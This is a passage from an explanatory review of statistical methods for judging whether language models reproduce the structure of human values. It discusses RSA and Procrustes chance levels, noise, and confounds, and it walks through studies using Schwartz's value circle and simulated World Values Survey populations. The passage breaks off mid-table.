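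RSA scores computed after shuffling the item labels average zero, but they vary more than they would if the distances were independent. Let *f* be the share of the variation in distances that comes from some items being far from all the others, and suppose it is the same in both matrices. For 20 items, which have 190 distances between them, the variance of the shuffled scores is *f*²/19 + (1 − *f*)²/170. For randomly scattered points, *f* is roughly a half, so the standard deviation is 0.12, compared with 0.07 for 190 independent observations, and about one shuffled score in 20 is 0.2 or higher.

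With very few items, even a perfect score is weak evidence. Model A in the four-item example had an RSA score of 1, but two of the 24 possible orders (the correct order and its reverse) give that score, so the p-value can't fall below 2/24, or 0.083.

Procrustes similarity has a different problem, because its chance level is above zero. The method tries every rotation and reflection and keeps the best, so it finds some agreement even between unrelated sets of points. Take two random sets of 140 points in three dimensions, with coordinates of average 0 and variance 1:

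1. The score is the sum of the singular values of HᵀM (the stretches in its decomposition), divided by ‖H‖ × ‖M‖.
2. Each of the nine entries of HᵀM adds up 140 random products, so its typical size is √140, or 11.8.
3. The singular values of a 3 × 3 matrix of standard normal numbers add up to 4.25 on average, so those of HᵀM add up to about 4.25 × 11.8 = 50.
4. ‖H‖ and ‖M‖ are each about √420, so their product is about 420.
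5. The expected score is 50/420, or about 0.12.

Similarity scores between random pairs of maps have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so roughly one pair in 20 scores above 0.17. Zheng and colleagues compare maps of this size, so a similarity of 0.12 in their study could mean no resemblance. The exact chance level depends on the shape of the data. It would be about 0.07 if one dimension contained nearly all the variation in both maps, and about 0.22 if there were ten equally important dimensions. The safest way to estimate it is to shuffle the actual data.

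In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) use the permutation null to correct the observed score. They find the threshold τ that only 5% of shuffles exceed, then rescale the observed score *s* to (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if *s* is below τ. For example, a Procrustes similarity of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.17 becomes 0.28.

They used this method to test the claim that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, raw Procrustes scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the language model's capability. After the correction, the correlation fell to 0.39. For a measure based only on which items are nearest neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85, so part of the resemblance was real.

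Reporting only the best of several comparisons also raises the score expected by chance. Suppose a researcher compares human values with each of 30 layers of a model and reports the best match. If the layers' scores were independent and each had a standard deviation of 0.12 under shuffling, the best score would average about 0.25 by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search on every shuffle, applying the same shuffle to all layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this with 500 shuffles for each pair of models.

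### Noise

Two random halves of the same human sample won't match perfectly, so no model should be expected to match people perfectly. The score between the halves is the split-half ceiling. Bollepally and colleagues calculate it for both per-item and structural agreement, which is necessary for comparing the two because a structural score of 0.6 may be closer to its ceiling than a per-item score of 0.8 is to its own.

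A model can score above the split-half ceiling without being more typical of people than people are, because each half contains only half the people and is noisier than the full sample. If the halves agree at 0.6, two full-sized samples would agree at about 2 × 0.6/(1 + 0.6) = 0.75, and a model with no noise of its own could reach √0.75, or 0.87, against the full sample.

Noise on the model's side matters just as much. The standard formula for its effect, known as attenuation, is

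observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × model reliability),

where reliability is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that isn't noise. If the true correlation between two structures is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.36 = 0.48.

A correlation matrix can easily have a reliability as low as 0.4. If a researcher estimates each correlation from 30 model runs, its standard error is about 1/√29, or 0.19, when the true value is zero. If all 10,153 pairs of items in Libovický's survey were unrelated, about 500 would still show correlations above 0.36 or below −0.36 by chance. If the true correlations instead have a standard deviation of 0.15, the reliability is 0.15²/(0.15² + 0.19²), or about 0.4. With 300 runs, the reliability would be 0.87, and the observed match would rise from 0.48 to 0.71 with no change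 in the model.

Dividing the observed score by the square root in the formula recovers the true correlation only if the reliability estimates are accurate. If the model's reliability were really 0.3, the same observed score of 0.48 would imply a true correlation of 0.92. Collecting more runs is usually better than relying on this correction.

Noise also makes distances too long. Even if two items have identical true positions, their measured positions will differ, so items on which a model's answers are unstable will look far from everything else. van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe cross-validated distances as the standard remedy. These multiply the difference between two items in one part of the data by the difference between the same two items in another part. The noise in the two parts is independent, so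 it averages out.

A confidence interval should also reflect the choice of people and items if the conclusion is meant to extend to other people and items. Schütt and colleagues show that resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times. Suppose people, items and noise each contribute a variance of 1. The true variance is 3, but this method gives 5. Resampling only people gives 2, and so does resampling only items. Schütt and colleagues therefore combine the three results as 2 × (2 + 2) − 5, which gives the correct variance of 3.

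In the WVS study by Williams and colleagues, the permutation null is close to 0 and the split-half ceiling is 0.999. But the intervals around the models' scores come from resampling only the models' answers, so they leave out the uncertainty from using ten particular groups. Each correlation between two items is computed from ten points, so if those groups are a sample of many possible ones, its standard error is about 0.33 when there is no true correlation. The split-half ceiling doesn't capture this uncertainty because both halves contain the same ten groups.

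### Where the variation comes from

The meaning of a correlation depends on what is varying.

| Correlation computed across | What a positive correlation between two items means |
|---|---|
| People | Someone who rates one highly tends to rate the other highly |
| Persona prompts | The model gives high ratings on both to the same kinds of people |
| Repeated runs | The two answers rise and fall together when the same prompt is run again |
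| Group averages | Groups with a high average on one tend to have a high average on the other |
| Countries | Countries with a high average on one tend to have a high average on the other |

These correlations can have opposite signs. In the next table, three people in each of three countries rate the importance of security and then of adventure.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
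|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Country Q | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Country R | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 | 8, 8 |

Within each country, people who care more about security care less about adventure, and the correlation between the two values is −1. Between the country averages, it is +1. Across all nine people it is +0.8, which hides the conflict between the two values that each of them would recognise. A model that had learned only the national averages would match the correlation between countries perfectly but reverse the one within them.

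The choice of level is therefore substantive, and researchers disagree about which level matters most. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews a dispute between those who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them and those who defend nations as powerful cultural units.

Human and model data often belong to different rows of the first table. Zheng and colleagues build their human map from differences between people and their model maps from differences between repeated runs of one model. A low score could then mean that the model organises values differently, or only that its runs don't differ in the ways people do.

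Treating runs as respondents assumes that each run has something like a stable outlook that shapes its answers to many questions. Researchers can check this in people by interviewing them again a month later. A run can't be interviewed again, but a researcher can ask the same question in different words within one conversation and see whether runs that give high answers the first time also do so the second time. If they don't, the differences between runs and the correlations between items are noise.

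Models also differ greatly in how much their answers vary when a question is repeated, and a model whose answers never varied would have no structure to measure. Wightman and colleagues asked ten models each of 53 survey questions 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 76.9% of the questions it answered, while DeepSeek V4 did so on 15.1%.

Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares the noise in models' answers with the differences between models. They asked 12 models ten questions from a well-known map of world cultures, varying the random seed and the wording of the instructions. In 49 of 117 valid model-question pairs (42%), the variation from seeds and wording together exceeded the spread between models. A change of tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries.

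The 42% figure probably overstates the problem. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two standard deviations, but independent sources of noise combine to less than their sum. Their ratio would also be high if all the models reliably gave nearly the same answer. Still, the result makes it hard to interpret differences between runs as differences in outlook, since changing the tone of a prompt can matter as much as changing the model.

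Williams and colleagues suggest linking each answer to the earlier ones, which would let researchers compute correlations across simulated individuals rather than group averages. This linking would also require a check on question order, because a model might stay consistent with whatever it answered first.

### High scores for the wrong reason

Passing the permutation test shows that two structures are related, but not why. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, built pairs of systems that work differently and still get high RSA scores. They trained one neural network to classify ordinary photographs and another to classify the same photographs with an added pixel whose position indicated the category. They chose the positions so that categories the first network represented as far apart had pixels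 far apart in the image.

The second network learned to rely on the pixel alone and performed near chance without it. But on images containing the pixel, its RSA score with the first network was nearly as high as the score between two normally trained networks. Other arrangements of the pixels gave much lower scores. Similarly, a network that relied on a small patch matched recordings from monkeys' brains as well as a normally trained network did.

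These arrangements were artificial because they required advance knowledge of the structure to be imitated. In a further experiment without that knowledge, the researchers placed the pixels according to an ordinary hierarchy of categories, with animate things in one region, inanimate things in another, and faces and bodies grouped within the animate region. This was enough to match human brain data as well as a network trained on natural images did.

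Value surveys have the same kind of hierarchy because their questions are grouped by topic. Suppose a survey has four topics with five items each, and the human distances average 1 within a topic and 2 between topics, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around those averages. A program that only matches shared keywords, and assigns a distance of 0 within topics and 1 between them, would get an RSA score of about 0.63. It would easily pass the permutation test without any information about which values conflict.

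Partial RSA can remove such a confound if the researcher knows what it is. *Compositionality in the semantic network*, a brain-imaging study, uses this method to control for simpler explanations of a match. For values, the researcher would build a third distance matrix from the topics or wording of the questions and calculate

(r(H,M) − r(H,T) × r(M,T)) / √((1 − r(H,T)²)(1 − r(M,T)²)),

where H, M and T are the human, model and topic matrices. If people and the model correlate at 0.70 with each other, and at 0.63 and 0.80 with the topic matrix, the score falls to 0.42. This may remove too much, because people's views on two religious questions go together partly for the reason that both are about religion. Shuffling items only within their topics is another option, and tests whether the model gets the finer distinctions right.

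Defenders of RSA reply that it leaves out such details on purpose. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Jörn Diedrichsen, whose work Dujmović and colleagues discuss, argue that two systems can have the same geometry while spreading the information differently over their neurons, and that the parts of a brain that read the information may need only the geometry. Dujmović and colleagues accept this, but object to ignoring which features of the images produce the geometry. They also say that they aren't condemning RSA itself, and that they haven't shown that confounds produced any published finding.

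How much a shortcut matters depends on the claim. In a simulated electorate, a shortcut that produces the right correlations does no harm as long as it keeps working. A claim that a model understands how values conflict needs stronger evidence, because a shortcut may fail on new questions. In the pixel experiments, the high scores disappeared when the images no longer contained the pixel. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), a later workshop paper from the same group, recommends changing the test images in theoretically motivated ways. The equivalent for a survey is to rewrite the items so that their wording varies independently of the values they measure.

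RSA can also give low scores to systems that do the same thing. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses simple neural networks mathematically and finds that some solutions to a task do not fix the geometry, so scores between networks with the same function vary unpredictably. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) adds that RSA can mislead when some features dominate the distances. This happens in survey data if a researcher mixes ten-point and four-point questions without rescaling them, because the ten-point questions then largely determine which items look similar.

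A score's trustworthiness can be tested on simulated data with a known origin. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) calls such simulations the gold standard. For values, a researcher could generate answers from several structures, such as Schwartz's circle and a simple division by topic, add realistic noise, and see whether the score identifies the structure that generated the answers.

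### Answering habits and unequal scales

Some respondents tend to agree with any survey item, regardless of its content. Suppose two items are exact opposites, so opinions on them have a correlation of −1, and each answer is the sum of an opinion and a habit of agreeing. If the variance of the habit is *v* times that of the opinion, the correlation between the answers is (*v* − 1)/(*v* + 1), which is 0 when *v* is 1 and +0.5 when *v* is 3. The imaginary countries P, Q and R could differ only because of this habit, with people in R rating everything highly.

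If people and a model share the habit, their structures may match because of it. In both, items that express approval would correlate with each other, and so would items that express disapproval, whatever their subject. Subtracting each respondent's average rating removes much of the effect but introduces negative correlations, which average about −0.11 for ten values of equal variance. Researchers therefore need to treat human and model data in the same way.

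A related problem arises when a survey question means different things in different countries. Researchers call the absence of this problem measurement invariance, and describe it with a simple model of an answer:

answer = *a* + *b* × value + noise.

Configural invariance means that the same items reflect the same value in every country. Metric invariance means that the slope *b* is also equal across countries, so a given difference in the value produces the same difference in the answers. Scalar invariance means that the intercept *a* is equal too. Without it, two countries whose people care equally about tradition can have different average answers, and the distance between them on a map of countries is partly an artefact of the survey.

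Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found that the value measures in the WVS lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. They cite stronger evidence of invariance for the 21 items based on Schwartz's theory in the European Social Survey. This is one reason to prefer those items when comparing correlations between values across countries. They also warn that language models have probably seen the WVS questions and published results during training. A model could then reproduce differences between countries from memory, including any that are artefacts.

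Measurement invariance is also in doubt between people and models. If a model's answers to the items on tradition don't correlate with one another as people's do, their average has no clear meaning and should not be compared with the human average. Comparing average value scores therefore requires structural evidence that the questionnaire measures the same values in people and models.

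## Value questionnaires: do models reproduce the circle of human values?

Schwartz's circle predicts how values will correlate in any population that fills in a value questionnaire. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025), first posted in 2024, was one of the first papers to test this prediction on language models.

### One questionnaire, five prompts

The questionnaire consists of 57 short portraits of people, three for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory. One portrait is of someone who thinks it important to look after those close to them. Respondents say how much each person resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Rozen and colleagues gave all 57 portraits at once to six models: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. All six are now several generations old. They tried five prompts:

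- The plain prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions.
- The value anchor added an instruction to answer as a person with one particular priority, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The phrases came from a different questionnaire, which has one for each value and one for animal welfare.
- The demographic prompt gave an age, a gender, an occupation and a hobby.
- The self-written persona was a description of two or three sentences that the model had produced earlier.
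- The names prompt gave a title and a surname from one of five ethnic groups.

Each model answered 300 times with each prompt at temperature 0 and 300 times at temperature 0.7. Temperature sets how random the choice of words is. At 0, a model nearly always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

The human reference was a survey of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. To compare structures, Rozen and colleagues took four steps:

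1. Score each value in each run from its three ratings.
2. Correlate every pair of values across the 300 runs, which gives a 19 × 19 correlation matrix.
3. Turn the matrix into a flat map by multidimensional scaling.
4. Fit this map to the human one by Procrustes alignment, and add up the squared distances between the two positions of each value.

They also ranked the values by their average ratings, after subtracting each run's overall average, and correlated this order with the human one.

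### The right order with the wrong structure

With most prompts, most models ranked values in roughly the same order as people do. Their rank correlation with people exceeded 0.8 in many cases and ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 with value anchors, about as high as the correlation between two human surveys. The human reference isn't a representative sample, so Rozen and colleagues compared its order of values with that of representative samples from the European Social Survey. The rank correlation was 0.79, apparently over ten broader values.

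The structural results varied far more. In the table, 0 would be a perfect match with the human map. The first figure in each cell is for temperature 0 and the second for 0.7.

| Structural mismatch | Plain | Value anchor | Demographic | Self-written persona | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.23, 0.22 | 0.53, 0.74 | 0.25, 0.22 | 0.32, 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87, 0.69 | 0.11, 0.11 | 0.42, 0.75 | 0.39, 0.28 | 0.71, 0.57 |
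| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80, 0.57 | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.60, 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61, 0.44 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.29, 0.22 | 0.37, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42, 0.82 | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.19, 0.16 | 0.39, 0.32 | 0.23, 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | –, 0.64 | 0.16, 0.17 | –, 0.15 | 0.31, 0.25 | 0.23, 0.19 |

Rozen and colleagues also report correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the value-anchor maps and the human one. These figures fit the formula

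mismatch = 1 − r²,

where r is the Procrustes correlation after both maps have the same size. So they repeat the value-anchor column on another scale and aren't separate evidence.

The chance level can also be calculated from the formula. Nineteen centred points on a flat map have 2 × 18 = 36 free coordinates. For two unrelated, roughly circular maps, the best rotation gives an average r² of 2/36, and allowing reflections as well raises this to about 3/36. Unrelated maps therefore have an average mismatch of about 0.92, and roughly one pair in 20 falls below 0.81. GPT-4's score with the plain prompt is what we would expect from a random arrangement of values.

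A researcher who chooses a prompt only by how well it reproduces the order of people's values can end up with a much worse structure. The clearest example is Gemini at temperature 0. With names in the prompt, its published averages give a rank correlation of 0.84 with people and a structural mismatch of 0.71. With value anchors, the rank correlation is slightly lower, at 0.79, but the mismatch is only 0.11.

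The plain-prompt scores should be read more cautiously, because a score near chance here mostly reflects a lack of variation in the answers. At temperature 0, the 300 runs of one prompt differ almost only in whether they use the male or female version of the portraits. Rozen and colleagues found minimal variation in these answers, and they couldn't compute the correlations for Gemma 2 27B because its scores for some values didn't vary at all.

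GPT-4 with the plain prompt was also the only clear failure on ranking. It ranked obeying rules first, where people ranked it 16th, and caring for close others 18th, where people ranked it first. Rozen and colleagues suspect artefacts of the training data. The answers could instead be sensible for a chatbot, which has rules to follow and no friends or family.

### Why naming one value produces a circle

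A value anchor names one value, but it changes the ratings of all the others. Rozen and colleagues ordered the ratings by each value's distance from the named value on the circle, then averaged them over all the anchors. Ratings were highest for the named value, nearly as high for its neighbours, and lowest on the far side of the circle. For five of the six models, the curve of average ratings was close to a sine wave.

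A curve of this shape is enough to produce the human map. Let θᵢ be the position of value i on the circle, and suppose its rating when the prompt names value a is

sᵢ(a) = mᵢ + A cos(θᵢ − θₐ),

where mᵢ is the model's usual rating of value i and A is the strength of the anchor. If the named values are spread evenly round the circle, then across all the anchors

- the average rating of value i is mᵢ, and
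- the correlation between values i and j is cos(θᵢ − θⱼ).

Neighbouring values, about 19 degrees apart, then correlate at 0.95, and values on opposite sides correlate at close to −1. Multidimensional scaling of these correlations produces a perfect circle.

The derivation also explains why the order of the values can be independent of their structure. The order depends only on the mᵢ, because the angles drop out of the averages. The mᵢ in turn drop out of the correlations, which depend only on the angles. A model that rated power above every other value would still produce a perfect circle if its ratings followed the curve.

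Real correlations between people's values are much weaker than this. *Value Faces* (2026) rated the values people showed in their conversations and found that correlations fell steadily with distance on the circle, from 0.26 for adjacent values to −0.17 for opposite ones. Ratings of single conversations are noisy, so the comparison is loose. But the mismatch score doesn't measure exaggeration. Shrinking every correlation by the same factor leaves the map's shape unchanged, and the alignment then removes the difference in size, so a simulated population whose values are far more strongly correlated than real people's could still match the human map perfectly.

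This explanation does not easily account for Gemma 2 9B. Its curve was the exception to the sine pattern, yet its mismatch of 0.10 to 0.11 is among the lowest in the study.

### Is the circle built into the prompts?

An obvious objection is that the researchers created the circle they found in the answers, because they told the model to hold values from all around the circle, one at a time. In human surveys the variation comes from the respondents, whereas here it comes from the prompts, which represent each value equally.

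The prompts supply the variation but not the circle. Suppose a model followed each anchor literally, raising the named value and leaving the other 18 unchanged. With 19 anchors, every pair of values would have the same correlation, −1/18, or about −0.06. No value would be closer to one than to another, and the map would match the human one only by chance. To produce a circle, the model has to add links between values that the prompt leaves out, for example that someone devoted to rules will also care about tradition and won't care much for excitement.

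The other columns of the table also help, because those prompts name no values. Gemma 2 27B had a mismatch of 0.15 when prompted with ages, genders, jobs and hobbies, slightly better than its 0.17 with value anchors at the same temperature. Gemma 2 9B had a mismatch of 0.12 with names alone. But with demographic details, Gemini's mismatch was 0.75 and GPT-4's was 0.74, so for some models the circle hardly appears until the prompt mentions a value.

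Giving the portraits one after another instead of all together made little difference to the anchored answers. The mismatch stayed at 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0 and rose from 0.10 to 0.14 for the 70B model. The circle is therefore unlikely to come from showing the models the whole list at once.

A subtler version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that the questionnaire's wording may already contain the circle. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) applied this technique to the questionnaire's portraits, without any respondents, and recovered the dimensions of human values about as well as human data do. It describes negative correlations as the challenging part. This makes sense because it is easier to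 tell that a text about rules differs from one about adventure than to tell that they conflict.

*Teaching Values to Machines*, published in May 2026, found signs that wording matters for prompts too. Its usual prompts describe each value at some length, and the descriptions of neighbouring values overlap. For example, those for benevolence and universalism both mention people's welfare. When the researchers shortened the prompts to just the value's name, the expected pattern of agreement and conflict only partly appeared.

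Rozen and colleagues' result is good evidence that models know which human priorities go together, which they call an implicit understanding of human value structures. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports similar arrangements among value directions inside a model's activations. But the good scores come from runs in which the model was playing somebody else, so they are very weak evidence of its own priorities.

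### Simulated populations and what they say they would do

*Teaching Values to Machines*, which Naama Rozen also co-wrote, extends the method to more recent models and tests whether the simulated people behave as their values suggest. The study used seven models, from Flan-T5-XXL to GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, and a 40-item questionnaire for Schwartz's ten original values. For each value, one prompt described a person who considers it very important, and each model answered every prompt 100 times.

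The researchers then had to decide how many of each kind of person a society contains. They drew on a human study in which up to 53% of people had no single dominant value. The structural score here is 1 minus the mismatch, so higher scores are better.

| Composition of the simulated population | Average score of the seven models |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of the ten value prompts | 0.794 |
| Human shares, leaving out people with no dominant value | 0.809 |
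| Human shares, with the 53% spread evenly over the ten values | 0.818 |
| Human shares, with the 53% answered by the model without a value prompt | 0.828 |
| Shares based on how well each prompt reproduces human correlations | 0.788 |

Individual models scored between 0.71 and 0.88, all far above the chance level of about 0.16, which is higher than before because there are only ten values. These scores correspond to mismatches of 0.12 to 0.29, so the newer models did no better than the older ones had with value anchors. Larger models within the study did not reliably score higher either. For example, GPT-OSS-120B scored lower than Llama 3 8B.

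The fourth composition did best for six of the seven models. Its advantage is small, and a larger one should not be expected, because adding respondents who always give the population's average answers changes none of the correlations, however many are added. The unprompted majority affects the structure only to the extent that its answers differ from that average or from one another. Most of the circle still comes from the minority with a value prompt.

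To study behaviour, the researchers gave the models five more questionnaires and correlated each value with each behaviour. They did the same with published human results, then correlated the two sets of correlations. With the fourth composition, this second correlation averaged 0.78 across the seven models for a game about giving money away, 0.73 for everyday behaviour, 0.64 for personality, 0.45 for choosing charities and 0.39 for helping others. Llama 3 8B scored −0.04 on helping others, which is almost no relation.

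The money game gives the most impressive of these figures but has the weakest human reference, a sample of 46 Israeli business students, so each human correlation has a standard error of about 0.15. The figure for everyday behaviour is more reliable because its human samples come from four countries. In every case, though, "behaviour" means an answer to a questionnaire, in which the models reported what the person they were playing would do. The models also answered the value and behaviour questionnaires separately, so only the shared value prompt connects the two sets of answers.

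One variation bears on the objection about naming values. The researchers showed the model a questionnaire already filled in by a value-prompted model, instead of a description of the value. The model had to work out from the ratings what kind of person it was playing. On average, the match with human value–behaviour links fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B, however, did slightly better with the ratings (0.68) than with the description (0.66), so it could infer a whole outlook from numbers alone. The researchers conclude that stronger models make better use of such hints, but Qwen3-235B, the best model on the behaviour questionnaires overall, scored only 0.17.

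### Is a human structure the right yardstick?

These studies all start from a theory of human values and test how closely models fit it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, started instead from the models' own words. Their method adapts an old idea in psychology, that the most important differences between people end up as words in the language. On this view, researchers can find those differences by collecting words and seeing which ones go together.

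They took a large body of text written by language models and had other models identify the values it expressed. This gave 1,183 different value words, which they reduced to 123 by removing near-duplicates. They then wrote a request for advice about each of the 123 values, such as whether to choose a career one loves or one that pays well. They put the requests to 33 models under 21 different prompts, which makes 693 simulated respondents. A further model rated how far each answer supported or opposed each value. Principal component analysis of these ratings produced five factors:

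| Factor | Values most closely tied to it |
|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity |
| Rationality | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic |

Some factors conflict and others go together, as Schwartz's values do. Risk-taking and rule-following have a correlation of −0.55, and social responsibility and rationality have a correlation of 0.40. Ye and colleagues also fitted the five factors to a circle and concluded that the structure is circular. This is a weak test, because five factors have only ten correlations, and fitting their positions on the circle uses up much of that information.

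Ye and colleagues argue that their system suits models better than Schwartz's does. On a standard index of fit, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.68, against 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad regions and 0.23 for his ten values. Researchers usually want at least 0.90, so none of the three describes the data well, and on a second index (RMSEA) Schwartz's versions scored slightly better. The comparison also favored their own system, because they built it from half of the measurements and tested it on the other half, whereas they assigned the 123 words to Schwartz's values by similarity of meaning. Their system correctly predicted which of two models is safer 87% of the time, compared with 81% and 74% for Schwartz's versions, but the margins of error were 9 to 16 points.

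The new system also resembles Schwartz's more closely than it first appears. Ye and colleagues measured the same respondents on Schwartz's ten values. Risk-taking correlates at −0.78 with security, −0.72 with conformity and 0.60 with self-direction, which makes it very nearly Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation. Social responsibility correlates positively with benevolence (0.65) and negatively with power (−0.35), much like his opposition between self-transcendence and self-enhancement.

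The prompts may be responsible for this. One of the 21 was a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, and the other 20 were Rozen and colleagues' value anchors. So 660 of the 693 respondents had been told to hold a particular value, nearly always one of Schwartz's. The method was meant to find the models' own value structure, but most of the variation it analysed came from the human structure. Rationality is therefore the most interesting of the five factors, since no respondent was told to hold it and none of Schwartz's values has a correlation above 0.5 with it. Ye and colleagues see it as a real divergence from human values, but it could also reflect style, since some models write more balanced advice than others.

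In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to predict which other values will change when someone pushes a model towards one value. They gave a questionnaire covering 17 values to two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. They changed the models' answers by assigning roles (a name, gender, job and personality type) and by amplifying single features inside the network, then used the results to estimate a graph of which values influence which. They also had GPT-4o draw a graph guided by Schwartz's theory, and tested both graphs on new roles and new questions.

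| Share of values that changed | Model's own graph: predicted to change | Model's own graph: others | Schwartz-based graph: predicted to change | Schwartz-based graph: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, internal features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, internal features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The graphs estimated from the models were modestly useful. The Schwartz-based graph was misleading, since in all four tests the values it marked as affected changed less often than the rest. This may be partly due to how GPT-4o drew the graph. Schwartz's theory also concerns which values are compatible, not which cause changes in which, and some of the 17 values, such as resilience and breadth of interest, aren't in it. In addition, the test counted any change in a value, whether or not it was in the direction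 the theory predicts. Still, a developer who wants to predict the side effects of steering a model would do better to measure that model than to rely on the human circle, even if the goal is for the model's values to match that circle.

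## Simulated surveys: do answers to different questions go together as they do in people?

Most of the prompts that best reproduced the circle of values named the values outright. But in a simulated opinion survey, the researcher usually tells the model only who the respondent is, such as a woman, a conservative or a German, and then asks about religion, crime, science and trust. The links between the answers have to come from the model.

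### Ten groups and two ways to imitate them

Williams and colleagues had one small model, Phi-3 Mini, answer WVS questions as ten groups: men, women, people over 30, older people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives. They used persona prompts in one version and OpinionGPT in the other. OpinionGPT adds a separate adapter for each group, which is a small set of weights trained on Reddit forums such as AskAGerman and AskConservatives.

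The fine-tuned model, OpinionGPT, matched the human answer distributions on single questions more closely than the persona prompts did for eight of the ten groups. The persona prompts also produced too little disagreement within each group. Depending on the group, the prompted model gave the same answer all 500 times on 6 to 17 of the 193 questions.

The researchers then correlated the answers to 175 of the questions across the ten groups, leaving out 18 whose options have no order. They repeated this with the questions averaged into 12 topics. In the table, "pattern" is the Pearson correlation between the human and simulated correlation matrices, and "size error" is the root mean square error (RMSE).

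| | Pattern, questions | Size error, questions | Pattern, topics | Size error, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Shuffled human data | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human data | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Persona prompts matched the human pattern better at both levels, while OpinionGPT had the smaller size error on single questions. Both were far below the human ceiling. A correlation of 0.158 means the simulated matrix accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in the human matrix.

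The shuffled data let us calculate a baseline for the size errors: the error of a model whose answers to different questions are completely unrelated. Shuffling ten group averages produces chance correlations with a mean square of 1/9. Subtracting that from the shuffled data's squared error, 0.849², leaves about 0.61, which is the mean square of the human correlations. The baseline is therefore √0.61, or about 0.78. The errors of OpinionGPT and the persona prompts are only slightly below this, and the 0.04 difference between them is small compared with either error.

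The mean squared correlation of 0.61 in the human data corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.78, positive or negative, which is very large for opinion research. The correlations are this large because averaging over thousands of people removes individual differences and leaves only a few large contrasts between groups. Dividing one by the mean squared correlation gives a rough count of the independent dimensions in a correlation matrix, here 1.6. So the ten groups differ along little more than one dimension, which probably runs from the Middle Eastern group to the Western ones. Men, women and the two age groups each pool respondents from every country in the survey, so their averages should sit near the middle.

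The persona prompt for women describes "a person that identifies as female" and includes no instruction to average over dozens of countries. OpinionGPT's adapter for women was trained on an English-language forum. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from comparing different populations under the same label. The correlations also don't depend on which group is which, so they would stay the same if a model swapped the Germans' and Middle Easterners' answers on every question. That mistake would show up only in the per-item scores.

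The topic results are less certain than their narrow published intervals suggest, because twelve topics form only 66 pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, the standard error of the pattern correlation would be about 0.12.

Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's separately trained adapters may have diverged, while persona prompts use one shared set of weights. That would explain why fine-tuning fits each group better but the relations between groups worse, though they don't test it. The model's size may also contribute. Reversing the order of the answer options moved Phi-3's average answer by about a fifth of the scale. The researchers reversed the order for half the samples to balance this out, but a model so sensitive to option order has limited ability to express subtle differences between groups.

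### Answers that fit together too tightly

Libovický counted each conversation as one respondent instead of working with group averages. In each conversation, one of four open models with seven to nine billion parameters answered 143 WVS questions. Libovický prompted the models either to give only a number or to reason step by step first.

The measure has two parts. The first is the Frobenius norm of a population's correlation matrix, which rises as the correlations get stronger, whatever their sign. When the norm is high, one of a person's answers can be used to predict much about the others. For example, strong national pride might go with slightly more worry about immigration among real people, but almost completely predict it in a rigid simulated population. The second part, the self-correlation distance, is the norm of the difference between the model's matrix and the human one.

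The table compares English-language answers with those of Americans, whose own norm is 1.66. All the model rows use random sampling.

| | Mean squared difference | Norm | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, with reasoning | 0.022 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.041 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
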